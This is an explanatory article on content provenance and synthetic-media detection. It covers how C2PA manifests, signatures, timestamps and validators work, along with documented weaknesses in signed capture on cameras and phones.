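# Content provenance, trusted reference databases and the detection of synthetic media

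## What it means to establish that a photo or recording is authentic

Content provenance is the history of a photo, video or sound recording, meaning who or what made it, when, and how it changed afterwards. It has become an urgent subject because generative AI makes convincing fabrications easy to make. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect synthetic media to overtake authentic media eventually, and most files to mix the two. There are three approaches to checking media. First, cameras, editing programs and AI generators can attach a signed record to the files they produce. The main standard for these records, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Second, fact-checkers, platforms and archives compare unknown files with material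 they already hold. Third, programs called detectors look for traces of fabrication in the file alone.

Suppose an anonymous account posts a ten-second clip of a minister at a lectern saying that the government will close a regional hospital. The account captions it "yesterday in parliament" and gives no source. Someone who asks whether the clip is "real" could be asking any of four questions, and the answer to one settles less about the others than people tend to assume.

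### Four questions about one clip

Provenance concerns who or what made the file. The clip could come from parliament's own cameras, a journalist's phone or a video generator.

A file has integrity if nobody has altered it since a given moment, so the choice of moment matters. Suppose the minister said "My opponents claim that the government will close the hospital", and somebody cut the first four words before posting. If that person then signs the ten-second file, it has perfect integrity from the signing onwards. Every remaining frame came from the camera, but the cut made before signing makes the opponents' claim sound like the minister's own.

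A file is authentic if it is what it is presented as, in this case a record of a minister announcing a closure in parliament yesterday. The trimmed clip, an unedited clip of a speech from 2019 and an AI-generated clip all fail that test.

The last question is whether the statement in the clip is true, that is, whether the hospital will close. Ministers can lie or be mistaken in authentic recordings. A fabricated clip can also announce a decision that the government has already taken, because its maker guessed correctly or learned of the decision from a leak.

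A photograph can have a well-documented origin and still be presented falsely. On 11 September 2026 a TikTok account posted a picture of a man falling from a tall building, with the words "we remember 911". Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to K.M. Chaudary of the Associated Press, who took it in Lahore on 9 May 2013, during an office fire that killed 25 people. The photo's provenance is therefore excellent, but its integrity is imperfect because the TikTok version is cropped and has music added. It is an authentic picture of the Lahore fire but not of the World Trade Center. Even the honest caption from 2013 seems to have contained an error, since it gave the building thirteen storeys and other reports gave nine. There was nothing synthetic for a detector to find, because a camera recorded the scene. If the photo had carried a signed record of its date and place, and that record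 had survived the crop, any viewer who opened it would have seen that the TikTok caption was false.

Real images in false contexts are the largest single category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle, according to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), which attributes their appeal to the legitimacy that a genuine photograph lends to the claim beside it. An earlier survey of misinformation images, *AMMeBa* (2024), found that AI-generated images rose abruptly from 2023, but manipulated content had still not overtaken manipulated context when data collection stopped at the end of that year. According to *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory's network of fact-checkers, 32 of the network's member organisations published 1,361 fact-checks in June 2026. Of these, 210, or 15%, dealt with content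 that AI had created or manipulated, up four percentage points from May. The total includes written rumours, so the other 85% are not all genuine photos with wrong captions. Still, a perfect detector of AI media would have been irrelevant to most of what those organisations checked.

Archivists drew similar distinctions long before digital files existed. Duranti's *Diplomatics* (1989), an account of the discipline that examines the origin and form of documents, treats legal, diplomatic and historical authenticity as wholly independent. A document is legally authentic if a public authority guarantees it, diplomatically authentic if it follows the practice of its stated time and place, and historically authentic if the facts in it are true. For example, a genuine birth certificate may give the wrong date by mistake. Conversely, medieval owners who had lost their charters to fire or war used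 counterfeit seals to forge replacements that correctly stated their rights.

The distinctions are more settled than the terms for them, and sources use "authenticity" differently. InterPARES's *authenticity*, a dictionary entry from a research project on digital records, uses the word to cover both being what a record purports to be and freedom from tampering. C2PA's explainer defines authenticity through facts that can be "cryptographically verified as not having been tampered with", which means integrity. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for, among other things, whether content truthfully represents events. A viewer who sees "authentic" on a badge cannot easily tell which of these meanings the badge's designer intended.

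Supporters and critics of C2PA agree more than their differing terms suggest. C2PA states that provenance alone cannot tell anyone whether content is true, accurate or factual. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded the coalition, add that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Golaszewski and colleagues, who are severe critics of the standard, also say that it supplies provenance signals, not proof of authenticity. They object that promotional material and public statements have sometimes overstated what the technology can do. The technical dispute is about how securely C2PA establishes the narrower facts of provenance and integrity.

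### The tools

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a fixed formula computes from a file. SHA-256, one of the formulas C2PA uses, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. C2PA likens the file and its record to two puzzle pieces that fit only each other. The drawback is that if a messaging app compresses the minister's clip even slightly, the hash changes completely, although no viewer could see a difference.

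A hash alone offers little protection, since anyone who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that the signer publishes. Small numbers can show how RSA, one of the older signature schemes, works. Suppose Parliament's press office keeps the number 7 secret, publishes the numbers 3 and 33, and wants to sign a clip whose hash is 4. The office computes 4⁷, which is 16,384, divides it by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. A newspaper then computes 16³, which is 4,096, divides it by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash of the clip it received. If someone has altered the clip so that its hash is 5, the check fails, and producing a signature that matches 5 requires the secret number. Anyone can work out the 7 from numbers this small, so real RSA keys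 use numbers of more than 600 digits in place of 33. In C2PA files, the signature covers a manifest, which contains the hash and statements about the file's origin and edits.

The newspaper now knows that whoever holds the private key signed the clip, but it does not yet know who that is, because anyone can generate a pair of keys and call them parliament's. An issuer can identify the holder in a certificate, a small document stating that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder until a certain date. The issuer signs the certificate with its own key. C2PA uses the X.509 format for certificates, as secure websites do. The clip's certificate might name parliament's press office and be valid for a year. How far the newspaper can trust it depends on how carefully the issuer checked the applicant and whether the holder has kept the private key from being stolen.

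Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint, or perceptual hash, should stay nearly the same when the file changes a little. One simple method shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and writes 1 for each cell brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. If a grid has four cells with brightness 200, 180, 40 and 60, the average is 120 and the code is 1100. After recompression and slight brightening, the cells might read 208, 191, 52 and 69, which raises the average to 130 but leaves the code at 1100. A different scene with cells of 50, 190, 170 and 40 gives 0110. Practical fingerprints are longer, and some come from machine-learning models, but as with this simple method, two unrelated pictures can produce the same code. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches.

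A watermark is a signal that an encoder places in the picture or sound itself and that a matching decoder can read. It can be visible, like a broadcaster's logo, or imperceptible. An encoder could invisibly mark a frame of the clip by raising the brightness by one step out of 255 at 100,000 secretly chosen pixels and lowering it by one step at another 100,000. The decoder has a list of both sets and subtracts the average brightness of the second from that of the first. The difference will be close to two in a marked frame and close to zero in an unmarked one. The encoder can combine many such patterns to write an identification number, which leads to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Designers can make a watermark robust, so that it survives ordinary editing, or fragile, so that slight changes destroy it and can therefore be detected.

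Cameras also record metadata, such as the date and exposure settings, in the Exif format. Without a signature, this metadata is easy to change, so it gives investigators little more than a lead.

### Three approaches, and what each needs beforehand

Signing at the source requires the most preparation. Before the minister begins to speak, somebody in the room must have a camera or publishing system with a key and a certificate, and the checker must have reason to trust the certificate's issuer. The record must also reach the viewer with the clip or be recoverable some other way. Watermarks belong in the same category because they also depend on cooperation from whoever makes or publishes the file. A newsroom can sign an old recording years later, but the signature is then evidence only of what the newsroom believes about the recording, not of what happened to the file before it was signed.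 A missing signature means little, since C2PA treats the records as optional and warns against judging a file's trustworthiness by their presence or absence alone.

A checker can compare a clip with known material without help from whoever posted it. The comparison requires a second item that the checker already trusts. This can be an earlier copy, as in the Lahore case, or another recording of the same speech, which the checker can use to verify the words moment by moment. Someone must have already collected that item, vetted it and made it searchable. Young and colleagues doubt that fingerprint matching can give the general public high-confidence results, partly because of false matches and the cost of storage at scale, but they value it for manual investigation in high-risk cases. Finding no match doesn't establish whether the clip is authentic, since the collection may not cover the event.

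Examining the file alone requires neither the maker's help nor a second copy, so it is the only approach available for a clip with no signature and no known related files. The people who build the detector must first know what genuine and fabricated recordings look like, usually from large numbers of examples of each. Even a flawless result would answer only part of the question, since *AMMeBa* notes that forensic analysis of pixels is ineffective when an authentic image carries a false claim.

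Judgments based on internal evidence have long gone wrong too. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck applied his rules for old parchments to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I and wrongly declared it a forgery. *Diplomatics* recounts that his error discredited all the charters of that dynasty. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon responded six years later with a treatise that compared the ink, script, seals and formulas of about two hundred documents.

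### Where the C2PA standard came from

The standard grew out of two projects that set out to solve different problems, the first provenance and the second integrity. Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019 at its MAX conference, with The New York Times and Twitter as partners. Its original goal, according to PetaPixel's *The First Standard to Assure a Photo's Authenticity Has Been Created* (2022), was permanent attribution, so that a creator's name would stay with the work. Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC, grew out of news production. It attached signals to a news item so that the audience could check that the item had arrived as the publisher sent it.

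Both efforts kept their own membership and advocacy but handed their technical specifications to a new body, C2PA, on 22 February 2021. C2PA (2021) announced its formation that day, with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as founders. C2PA (2021) released the first specification as a draft on 1 September and took comments until the end of November. According to Adobe's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021), drafting took eight months. Version 1.0 came out on 26 January 2022, and C2PA (2022) presented it as the first specification of its kind. A product certification program started in late 2025. By February 2026 the standard had reached version 2.3, with support for live video, and C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026.

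## How a signed manifest records a file's origin

A C2PA manifest contains a set of statements about a file, a list of those statements, and a signature on the list. Version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026), dated 5 January, describes how one program builds a manifest and another, the validator, checks it. The signature covers the list directly and everything else through hashes, which determines most of what a manifest can establish.

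### Building the manifest

Suppose a press photographer photographs the minister at the lectern with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first writes assertions, which are labelled pieces of data about the file. One might hold the camera model and lens, and another a thumbnail of the picture. A further assertion lists actions, and since version 2.1 of the standard, an ordinary manifest must record either that the program created the file or that it opened an existing one.

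One required assertion is the hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to the file's exact bytes. Without it, anyone could attach the camera's assertions to a different picture.

Next the camera writes the claim, which lists every assertion by its position in the package and its hash. For example, the claim contains the hash of the assertion that names the camera model, but not the name itself. If somebody later edits that assertion to name another camera, its hash will no longer match the one in the claim.

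The claim sorts the assertions into two lists, "created" and "gathered". The standard attributes created assertions to the signer. Gathered assertions come from elsewhere in the workflow, and the standard does not attribute them to the signer, although the signature still protects them from alteration. A caption that the photographer types, such as "Minister announces hospital closure", belongs in the gathered list, so the certificate in the camera is not evidence that the caption is true.

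The camera now signs the claim with its private key. C2PA permits several signature schemes, including RSA with keys of at least 2,048 bits. The camera stores its certificate and those of any intermediate issuers beside the signature, so a validator needs only the certificates at the top of the chain.

A trusted timestamp is optional. The camera's own clock may be wrong, so the camera can send a hash of its signature to a timestamp authority, an outside service that adds the current time and signs the result. This proves that the signature existed by then. It also lets a validator confirm years later that the camera signed while its certificate was valid. Otherwise, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. A camera with no internet connection can't get a timestamp when it signs, but a program can add one later in an update manifest, which adds statements without changing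 the picture.

### Fitting it into the file

The manifest is normally embedded in the file it describes. This creates a circular problem, because the camera has to hash a file that contains the manifest, and the manifest contains the hash. C2PA solves this by letting the hash skip part of the file, called an exclusion range.

In a JPEG, the manifest sits in segments labelled APP11, ahead of the picture data. Suppose the picture is 4,000,000 bytes and the camera inserts a 50,000-byte manifest at position 1,000. The camera hashes bytes 0 to 999 and bytes 51,000 to 4,049,999, and the hard binding records that it skipped 50,000 bytes from position 1,000. The manifest's exact size can't be determined until after signing, so the camera reserves blank space first and fills in the real values afterwards. If the signature is too big for the space, the camera has to start again with more padding. Byte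 ranges are the simplest form of hard binding, but for JPEG and PNG, C2PA recommends a version that hashes the named sections of the file.

An MP4 video consists of containers called boxes, one of which holds the pictures and sound. The program lists the boxes that the hash leaves out, such as the one with the manifest, and hashes the rest. That works badly for streaming, since a viewer who joins halfway through doesn't have the whole file. C2PA therefore supports hashing in pieces with a Merkle tree. For a video in four pieces, the program computes the hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4, hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34, and hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root. A viewer who has only the third piece computes h3, receives h4 and h12 from the sender, uses them to compute h34 and then the root, and checks that the root matches the signed one. With 1,024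 pieces, the viewer needs only ten hashes from the sender.

Some formats, such as BMP, have no room for added data. The manifest then has to sit elsewhere, for example on a server.

### A photo, a crop and an AI edit

The photographer's newspaper now crops the picture in an editing program and then uses an AI tool to replace a distracting banner behind the minister with plain wall. Both programs support C2PA. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the record grows like this:

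| Step | Signer | Hash of the picture file | Link to the previous manifest | Manifests in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo taken | Camera | a41c | None | 1 |
| Picture cropped | Editing program | 5e90 | 1b77 (hash of the camera's manifest) | 2 |
| Banner replaced | AI tool | d207 | 8f32 (hash of the editor's manifest) | 3 |

Each edit changes the picture's hash but leaves the earlier manifests unchanged. The editing program copies the camera's manifest into the new file and adds an assertion naming the original photo as an "ingredient", with the hash 1b77. The AI tool does the same with the cropped picture, and its list of actions should record that part of the new picture came from a generative model. Someone who opens the final file can read separately signed records of the capture, the crop and the AI edit.

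However, only the newest hard binding can be tested against the file, which no longer contains the bytes that produced a41c. The validator can confirm that the camera signed a statement about some picture with that hash and that the editing program named this picture as its starting point. Unless someone still has the original, viewers have to trust that the program did nothing except crop it. The camera's thumbnail helps somewhat, because a viewer can compare it with the final picture by eye.

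Suppose somebody wants to hide the AI edit and deletes only the last manifest. The editor's manifest is then the newest, but it contains the hash 5e90 and the file hashes to d207, so the check fails. The check also fails if someone makes the AI edit in a program that ignores C2PA and leaves the old manifests in place. Deleting all three manifests is more effective because it leaves a picture with no credentials, like most pictures in circulation.

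A preserved history can also reveal too much. If the newspaper cropped the photo to protect a bystander, the camera's thumbnail still shows that person. C2PA therefore lets a later program redact an assertion by removing it and leaving a record of the removal. The program can't rewrite the assertion, and it isn't allowed to redact the list of actions or the hard binding. The World Privacy Forum cautions that products could override some of C2PA's privacy guidance and mechanisms.

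### How a validator checks the file

A validator starts with the newest manifest, which C2PA calls the active manifest. If there is none, the check provides no information about the picture. If the claim is missing or unreadable, the cause could be a software fault or a damaged file as easily as tampering.

The validator then checks the signature. If the check fails, the claim is not the one the signer signed. If it succeeds but the certificate does not lead back to an issuer on the validator's trust list, the statements are intact but the signer's identity is unconfirmed. Such signers may still be reputable, so IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a page of results from the news-technology body's crawl of news sites, puts them in a separate category and gives Adobe and Canva as examples.

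The validator then compares the certificate's validity dates with the timestamp, or with today's date if there is no timestamp. A failure here often means only that the certificate has expired since the file was signed. A revoked certificate is more serious, because someone may have signed the file with a stolen key.

The validator then recomputes the hash of each assertion. A mismatch means that someone changed the assertion after the signing. Some assertions point to data on a server, which the validator does not normally fetch or check. The validator also examines the ingredients. If the camera's manifest fails but the AI tool's passes, the AI tool's assertions are intact but the record of the capture is unreliable.

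Finally, the validator hashes the file and compares the result with the hard binding. A mismatch shows that some byte has changed since the last signature, but not which byte or why. Of 6,845 images that IPTC had analysed by July 2026, only 15 had a manifest. Thirteen of these passed, one had an expired certificate, and one had changed after signing. According to IPTC, such changes usually happen because a delivery network has re-encoded the image to make it load faster. A failed hash is therefore weak evidence of deception, at least on news sites.

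C2PA sorts the outcomes into states with technical meanings. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the rules of the format. It is "valid" if its signature also checks out, the dates are in order and nobody has revoked the certificate. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads to an accepted issuer. A separate check of whether the manifest matches the file determines whether the file is a "valid asset". A valid manifest can therefore come from an unknown signer, or be in a file that somebody has since altered.

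### What a valid manifest proves

When every check succeeds, the manifest proves that the signer made these statements about the file's bytes, except any that the hash skipped. A timestamp, if present, also proves that the signature existed by that time. All of this assumes that nobody else had the signer's key.

The signer is usually hardware or software rather than a person. Version 2.0 removed people and organisations from the roles that a manifest describes and introduced a default trust list for hardware and software. The newspaper's picture therefore has signatures from a camera and two programs, none of which establishes who took the picture or asked for the banner to be removed.

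Nor does the signer stand behind everything in the file. Suppose the picture comes with a GPS location. How much a viewer can rely on it depends on where the camera put it:

| Where the location is | Would the checks reveal a change? | Does the standard attribute it to the signer? |
|---|---|---|
| Exif metadata outside the hash | No | No |
| Exif metadata inside the hash | Yes | No |
| Gathered assertion | Yes | No |
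| Created assertion | Yes | Yes |

C2PA states that a signer is not responsible for the accuracy of an Exif location, even if the hash protects it. To take responsibility, the signer must copy the location into a created assertion. The location could still be false, for instance because the camera received a bad GPS signal.

A BBC video from Haiti illustrates these limits. In March 2024 the BBC introduced credentials that confirm the source of a picture or video and explain how journalists checked that it was authentic, according to BBC News' *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes the aim as putting the journalists' verification work into the published file. The Haiti video, which carried the new credentials, showed an incident at a cemetery, with the sound of gunfire. BBC News acknowledged in a correction on 28 March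 that a social media user had misleadingly edited in some of that gunfire from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted the passage and updated its commentary.

The cryptography worked correctly. The user altered the sound before the BBC signed the video, so the hard binding protected the altered sound. The provenance was accurate for the BBC's part, and the file had integrity from the moment of signing. The journalists were wrong to judge the recording authentic, and a validator cannot test that judgment.

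Muting the sound to correct the video changes its bytes, so the corrected version needs a new manifest. Anyone who had saved the first version would still have a file that passes the checks, because a correction on a website changes neither that file's bytes nor its signature. The credentials still had some value because they identified the BBC, which had to correct the video, as the organisation that had vouched for it.

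### Bytes outside the hash and replaceable timestamps

The standard worked as intended in the Haiti case. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that it also falls short of its own security goals, and they describe two problems in the manifest's structure.

Exclusion ranges, the parts of a file that the signed hash does not cover, can include more than the manifest. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach credentials to every photo taken with the built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025) report in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the app earned the highest security rating C2PA currently defines. Yet the Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS location in an exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one such photo and opened it in ProofMode Verify, a validator that conforms to the standard. The program displayed the false location and did not detect the change.

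Leaving the location out of the hash has a privacy benefit, since people often want to remove it before sharing a photo, and doing so would make the file fail validation if the hash covered it. But the exclusion also lets anyone insert a false location. C2PA's redaction mechanism looks like a better fit because it allows removal but not replacement, although it requires software that can process manifests. Golaszewski and colleagues propose additional signatures.

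The demonstration leaves the hard binding intact, because the binding never covered the location. Golaszewski and colleagues note that C2PA promises only to detect changes to "certain bits", whereas they consider it essential to detect any change to the file. The immediate harm comes from the display, because a viewer who sees a location beside a successful check will naturally assume that the check covered the location. Validators could reduce this harm by clearly marking unprotected data or hiding it.

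The timestamp problem lies deeper in the design. The timestamp authority signs a hash of the camera's signature, so the timestamp refers to the signature. Under this scheme, the signed claim can't refer back to the timestamp, because the camera has to sign before it requests one. Someone can therefore remove the timestamp and replace it with another. Golaszewski and colleagues found the weakness through a formal-methods analysis, which involves modeling a protocol mathematically to work out what an attacker could do. They then altered the timestamp on an actual image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

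An honest authority certifies only the present time, so a replacement timestamp from one can make a photo look newer but not older. The new date must also fall within the life of the camera's certificate. That still leaves plenty of room for abuse, because passing off old pictures as new is a common form of deception. A picture of last winter's flood, for example, could be given a timestamp from this week. Timestamps are more reliable as evidence of an early date, because a March timestamp from a trusted authority shows that the signature existed in March.

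C2PA also allows the camera to include a "claimed" signing time inside the signature. Nobody can alter this time later without invalidating the signature, but it comes from the device's clock and the standard does not treat it as trusted. A large gap between the two times would at least be a reason to investigate. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend including timestamped assertions in the signed data.

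Researchers have also found that validators contradict one another, so the same image can pass in one tool and fail in another. This is partly because the C2PA specification requires a validator to support at least one version of the standard and allows it to ignore elements from versions it doesn't support. Two validators can therefore both follow the specification and still interpret the same manifest differently.

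### Changes to the specification

The standard has changed considerably since its first release, and some of the features that critics object to are fairly recent. The specification's own version history includes these changes:

| Version | Date | Changes that affect manifests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2021 | First release |
| 1.1 | September 2022 | More secure hashing for MP4-type files |
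| 1.2 | October 2022 | Support for the DNG and TIFF photo formats; a field for the type of source behind an action |
| 1.3 | April 2023 | Hashing by named sections; support for WebP, GIF and AVI |
| 1.4 | November 2023 | Compressed manifests; support for ZIP-based documents |
| 2.0 | January 2024 | No more human or organisational actors; default trust list; created and gathered assertions |
| 2.1 | September 2024 | Well-formed, valid and trusted states; compulsory checking of ingredients; new timestamp method |
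| 2.2 | May 2025 | Option to leave ordinary metadata out of byte-range hashes; later timestamps through update manifests |
| 2.3 | December 2025 | Live video; plain text; fields for the specification version and trust list in use |

These dates can be slightly earlier than publication, as with version 1.0. With version 2.1, C2PA said it had addressed every publicly disclosed security vulnerability, but Golaszewski and colleagues find weaknesses in versions 2.2 to 2.4.

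Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification is relevant to some of the points that Golaszewski and colleagues raise. They name missing version numbers as one cause of contradictory results, and a program can now record which version it followed, although validators are free to ignore the field. The specification also limits each manifest to one timestamp, where earlier versions allowed several, but someone could still swap that timestamp for another. It advises programs to include Exif metadata in the hash "where possible" but doesn't require it. C2PA described the release as an update to how it validates data and detects tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues credit both version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

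### Flaws in the shared software

A validator can also fail because of mistakes in its code, whatever the specification requires. Many tools rely on the same open-source libraries, so a single bug can affect many of them. IPTC, for example, checks its images with a library written in Rust, and Adobe issues security bulletins for that library.

Several flaws in these libraries became public in 2026. On 12 May, Adobe's *Security updates available for Content Credentials SDK* (2026) announced fixes for flaws that could crash an application, and reported no known attacks. The public register of software vulnerabilities gives each flaw a CVE number and often a severity score out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34712* (2026), dated 9 June, describes another crash flaw, scored 7.5. sec-certs' *CVE-2026-48296* (2026) lists a medium-severity flaw from 14 July. Another Adobe bulletin announced fixes for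 two more crash flaws, CVE-2026-48438 and CVE-2026-48439, both scored 7.5.

A crash leaves a newsroom or platform without an answer, but doesn't give it a false one. Two other entries are more worrying. Adobe gave CVE-2026-48290 a score of 8.2 because it could let an attacker gain more privileges than intended. The security tracker for NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a flaw that could let an attacker bypass a security feature and gain unauthorised write access without any action by the user. Adobe has released corrected versions of the libraries, but products that include an old copy remain exposed until their makers update them.

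## Signing at the moment of capture

A valid manifest shows that somebody's key signed certain bytes, but not that the bytes came through a lens. A program on a laptop can sign a generated picture as easily as a photo. Signed capture, in which the camera, phone or recorder signs while it records, is an attempt to close that gap. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The private key cannot leave the device.
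2. The device signs only what its sensor recorded.
3. The sensor faced a real scene.

No signature can establish what stood in front of the lens, although the argument for signing is that the file shows something that happened if all of these conditions hold. Since 2011, engineers have made it much harder to extract a key from a camera, but getting a device to sign a picture it never took has turned out to be easier.

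### The key cannot leave the device

Gary Friedman, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described signed capture in a 1993 article, *The Trustworthy Digital Camera*. In his design, a processor inside the camera holds a private key, hashes each picture and signs the hash before the file leaves the camera. Today's cameras do much the same and add a manifest and a certificate.

Canon and Nikon later sold verification systems to customers who needed photographic evidence, such as police forces. Canon's cameras attached a keyed code to each picture. Unlike a digital signature, this code is made and checked with the same secret. In November 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov, of the Russian software company ElcomSoft, showed that he had extracted the secrets from several Canon cameras. ElcomSoft published fakes that passed Canon's check, including one of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the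 Moon. Cameras of the same model shared a secret, so a forger needed to extract it from only one of them. In April 2011 ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera too. After such a leak, the check can no longer distinguish genuine pictures from forgeries, even if the genuine ones are years old.

Newer designs keep the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that the main operating system can't read. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes such prototypes from a project that has run since 2020 with partners including Canon, Leica and Reuters. The enclave generates the key pair itself and has no command for exporting the private key. The camera's software passes in a hash and gets a signature back.

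Google's Pixel 10 phones keep their signing keys in a separate security chip, the Titan M2. The chip seems to protect them well. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) attacks the phones' credentials by another route, but acknowledges that even someone with full control of the phone can't extract the keys. The phones also use a new key for every picture, mainly for privacy, so that nobody can link two photos through their certificates. This also means that one stolen key would do far less damage than Canon's shared secret did.

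The certificate issuer still has to know that a key is in such a chip and not on a forger's laptop. Android phones prove this through attestation. The chip contains a key that the manufacturer vouches for. When the camera app needs a certificate, the chip generates a new key pair and signs a report with the vouched-for key. The report contains the new public key and some facts about the phone:

- whether the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, is locked
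- whether the system software is the vendor's own
- which security update the phone is running

Google's server issues a certificate only if the report is in order. People who unlock the bootloader to install modified software therefore get no certificates.

A phone can fetch certificates in advance, so signing works without a connection. An offline phone can't reach a timestamp authority, so Pixel 10 phones use a protected clock to make their own trusted timestamps. Lynch and Hanna present this as part of the design. Buchanan (2026) is "highly sceptical" of the clock in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* but has not tested it.

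### The device signs only what its sensor recorded

A security chip cannot verify that the hash it receives came from a photo, so the software between the sensor and the chip must also be trustworthy. The best-documented failures of signed capture have happened in that software.

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within days, Adam Horshack found that the camera's overlay feature could combine an outside image with a genuine exposure, and that the camera would sign the result. He didn't need the private key, and according to Golaszewski and colleagues, he signed an AI image this way. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, but some validators still accept them. Revocation also withdraws support from the genuine photos that honest users signed with the same certificates.

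Sony's cameras have a related weakness by design. Sony gives photographers free C2PA certificates that can sign any file, so a signature made with one doesn't show that a Sony camera took the picture. The file also needs a proprietary Sony signature to show that, and only Sony's cloud service can check both signatures together.

The failure on Android is harder to repair. On 25 August 2026 Buchanan published an AI-generated picture with credentials that marked it as an unedited photo from the Pixel Camera app. He also uploaded a video that no camera had captured, and YouTube labelled it "captured with a camera". Google seems to have removed that label the same day, but the method still worked.

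Buchanan took full control of a phone through a security flaw instead of officially unlocking it. This leaves the bootloader locked, and the system software appears to be the vendor's own. The attestation report therefore looks normal, and Google's server issues certificates to a phone that the attacker controls. The attacker can't copy the private key but can have the chip sign any file with it.

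Buchanan first used a cheap physical attack on the phone's hardware, a kind that updates mostly can't fix in existing devices. By the time he published, he no longer needed it, because freely available software could take over fully updated Pixel phones. Such flaws are not especially rare. Project Zero (2026), a security research team at Google, reported that a full exploit for one in the Pixel 10 took less than a day to write.

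Google accepted that the vulnerability was real but marked the report "Won't fix (infeasible)", saying that a true fix would require an impractical redesign of the operating system's software. Buchanan had similarly concluded that C2PA on Android is broken in a way that nobody can realistically patch. He notes that governments and phone-forensics companies collect unpublished flaws, and that these are the groups one would least want to be able to forge signatures.

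Probably very few people will break into a phone to fake a photo, but one compromised phone can sign pictures for any number of customers over the internet. Forgers will also concentrate on pictures that matter. If 100 out of ten million signed photos are forged, a photo picked at random is almost certainly genuine. But if 20 of those forgeries go to a newsroom that also receives 80 genuine signed pictures of dramatic events, a fifth of the signed pictures its editors see are fake. A phone's signature is therefore good evidence that a photo isn't a casual fake, but it is weak evidence when somebody has a lot to gain from forging it.

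### Why ordinary offline devices fall short

Seven months before Buchanan's demonstration, Young and colleagues concluded that a conventional offline device, such as a camera, can't give high-confidence results. They call a result high-confidence when a checker can, under defined conditions, verify with certainty what the record claims about a file's origin and changes.

Their reasoning depends on who controls the machine. In a data centre, the administrators of a signing service want it to work properly. On most other devices, the administrator is the owner, who may be the forger. Most operating systems let the administrator replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but little stops an unauthorised program from using it. The manifest will then pass every check, even though its statements may be false.

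Young and colleagues would therefore keep the key in the enclave, run the program that writes the manifest there too, and have the device protect the path by which pictures reach it. They consider this especially hard on PCs, where most applications would need extensive redesign. They call it "relatively tractable" on phones, partly because Android and iOS can detect whether a phone has been rooted, meaning that somebody has gained full control of its software. Buchanan's work suggests they were too optimistic about Android, since phones he had rooted through a flaw passed as unmodified.

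They also worry that false records from insecure devices will damage the reputation of records signed in the cloud. They recommend certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is, which C2PA has supported since version 2.3. Still, they don't want to restrict signing to the cloud, because many of the places where photographic evidence matters most have poor or interrupted internet access.

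### Signing inside the sensor

In September 2026, Apple announced Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. Apple (2026) explains that the sensor starts up in a special mode and signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives it. The sensor's own firmware can't modify the data either. If the design works, malicious software on the phone could delete a picture but couldn't pass off a different picture as one the sensor captured. The phone's secure enclave signs the few values that come from elsewhere, such as the focal length.

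The signed data isn't yet a viewable picture. A typical sensor records only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two. Other manufacturers process the picture first and sign the result, which gives an attacker a chance to interfere before it is signed. Apple instead sends the signed data to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see what they process. The servers turn the data into a finished picture that carries an Apple signature, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) notes.

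Apple also uses two timestamps. The phone requests one from Apple's timestamp service about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest. After taking a picture, it requests another. If the last timestamp before the picture is from 14:03 and the next is from 14:11, the photographer must have taken the picture within those eight minutes. A photographer with no signal between 9:00 and 17:00 would get a window of at least eight hours.

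In October, Buchanan published a picture of winning lottery numbers with a genuine timestamp from hours before the draw. He had put part of the file in an exclusion range, which the hash does not cover, so he could change the picture after getting the timestamp. An early timestamp on a C2PA file is therefore good evidence that the picture existed by then only if the hash covers the picture.

Apple criticises C2PA-based systems because they attach the record after capture, which leaves them open to compromise anywhere in the editing chain. This criticism fits the Nikon and Pixel failures well. It applies more to how manufacturers have built their devices than to the standard, since a C2PA manifest could include a signature from the sensor as one of its assertions.

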